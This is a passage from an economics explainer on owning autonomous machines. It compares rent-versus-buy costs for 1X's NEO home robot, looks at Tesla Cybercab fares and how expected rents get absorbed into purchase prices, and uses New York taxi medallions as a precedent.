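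The same 10,000 miles in Tesla's own taxis would cost $20,000 at today's Austin fare, so a household that can make most of its trips inside the service area saves about $10,000 a year by owning. If fares fell to 96 cents a mile, the taxis would cost $9,630 and the saving would disappear. The household could then have had the same rides without spending $29,990 on a car.

The comparison makes the Cybercab look slightly better than it is, because a family that also needs a car for trips outside the service area, or for more than two people, has to pay for both.

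### A home robot that earns nothing

The owner of 1X's NEO can't earn money with it, so its accounts have no revenue. She gets hours back instead.

Renting costs $499 a month and buying costs $20,000, so the two cost the same after about 40 months. Several things move that point:

- At 5% interest, it comes after about 45 months.
- If repairs cost her $1,000 a year once the three-year warranty ends, and interest is left out, the point moves only to 41 months.
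- If she could sell the robot for $3,000 at the end, it would come down to about 34 months. But 1X forbids resale, so she should count on nothing.

A household that expects to replace its robot within three years should therefore rent. That seems likely for a first-generation machine.

Suppose NEO saves a household ten hours a week, or 520 hours a year, and lasts five years. An owned NEO costs $4,620 a year, or $8.88 for each hour saved, while a rented one costs $11.52 for each hour saved. If it saves only five hours a week, the hourly costs double to $17.77 and $23.03, and the household might do better with a human cleaner. Time spent booking remote sessions, clearing the floor and redoing badly folded laundry must be subtracted from the hours saved. Nobody will know how many hours NEO saves until customers have used it for a while.

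If the household values its time at $20 an hour, ten hours a week are worth $10,400 a year, and the household is $5,780 better off after the cost of the robot.

Competition among owners can't take that away, because the household doesn't sell cleaning. Competition only makes hiring cheaper. At the competitive price, hiring for the same 520 hours would cost $2,340 a year, and the household might regret buying the robot.

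A fee for the model would reduce the household's gain. NEO's purchase price now includes the model, but if 1X began charging buyers $200 a month after the warranty ended, the household's yearly cost would rise from $4,620 to $7,020, and its gain would fall from $5,780 to $3,380. Having already spent the $20,000, the household would keep the robot even at a much higher fee, up to the full $10,400 a year if it had no other way to get the chores done.

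Low hire prices protect the household here. If it can hire somebody else's robot to do the work for $2,340 a year, it won't pay much more than that to keep its own running. Competition among people who rent out robots makes their investment a bad one, but it also limits what a supplier can charge a household. This protection is weaker if the hired robots run on the same supplier's model, because the supplier can raise their fees too.

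An hourly charge would suit the household better than a flat fee, because the example robot's model fee of $3,000 a year comes to $5.77 an hour when the robot does only ten hours of chores a week.

### When the price of the robot absorbs the rent

Suppose everyone were sure that a Cybercab would earn $23,335 a year in rent for five years. At 5% interest, that income is worth about $101,000 today. Buyers would therefore bid the car's price up from Tesla's $29,990 list price to about $131,000. At that price, the user cost would be $30,262 a year, which equals what the car brings in after its other costs, so the owner would earn only the ordinary return.

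The certain income would all go to whoever held the car, or the right to buy one, before the price rose. Tesla would have little reason to leave that income to the customer. It could raise the price, the subscription or the commission, and its resale penalty already stops an invited buyer from reselling the car at a profit.

If people expected other owners to arrive and end the rent after two years, the rent would be worth about $43,000 and the price would rise to around $73,000. A buyer at that price would lose a lot of money if the competition came after one year. Uncertainty lowers the price further, so a car with a high possible income can still sell cheaply. A buyer at $29,990 makes a large gain only if the car's income exceeds what both Tesla and the other buyers expected.

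New York's taxi medallions, the permits that yellow cabs need, followed this pattern. The city issued them in 1937 for $10 each and added very few for decades. By 2014 a medallion cost more than $1 million. The early holders and their heirs made fortunes, while a driver who borrowed to buy one in 2014 paid most of the income from scarcity to the seller and the lender. Then Uber and Lyft brought in tens of thousands of cars that didn't need medallions, and the price fell below $200,000. In 2021 the city agreed to guarantee reduced loans of up to $170,000 for owners who could no longer pay.

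A subsidy for robot buyers would work in much the same way. If a government gave every Cybercab buyer $10,000, each owner's yearly cost would fall by about $2,310. The first recipients would keep that money while fares stayed up. The break-even fare would fall by 10 cents a mile, and riders would get the benefit as more people bought cars. If Tesla couldn't build cars fast enough to meet the extra demand, it could raise the price by up to $10,000 and keep the subsidy itself.
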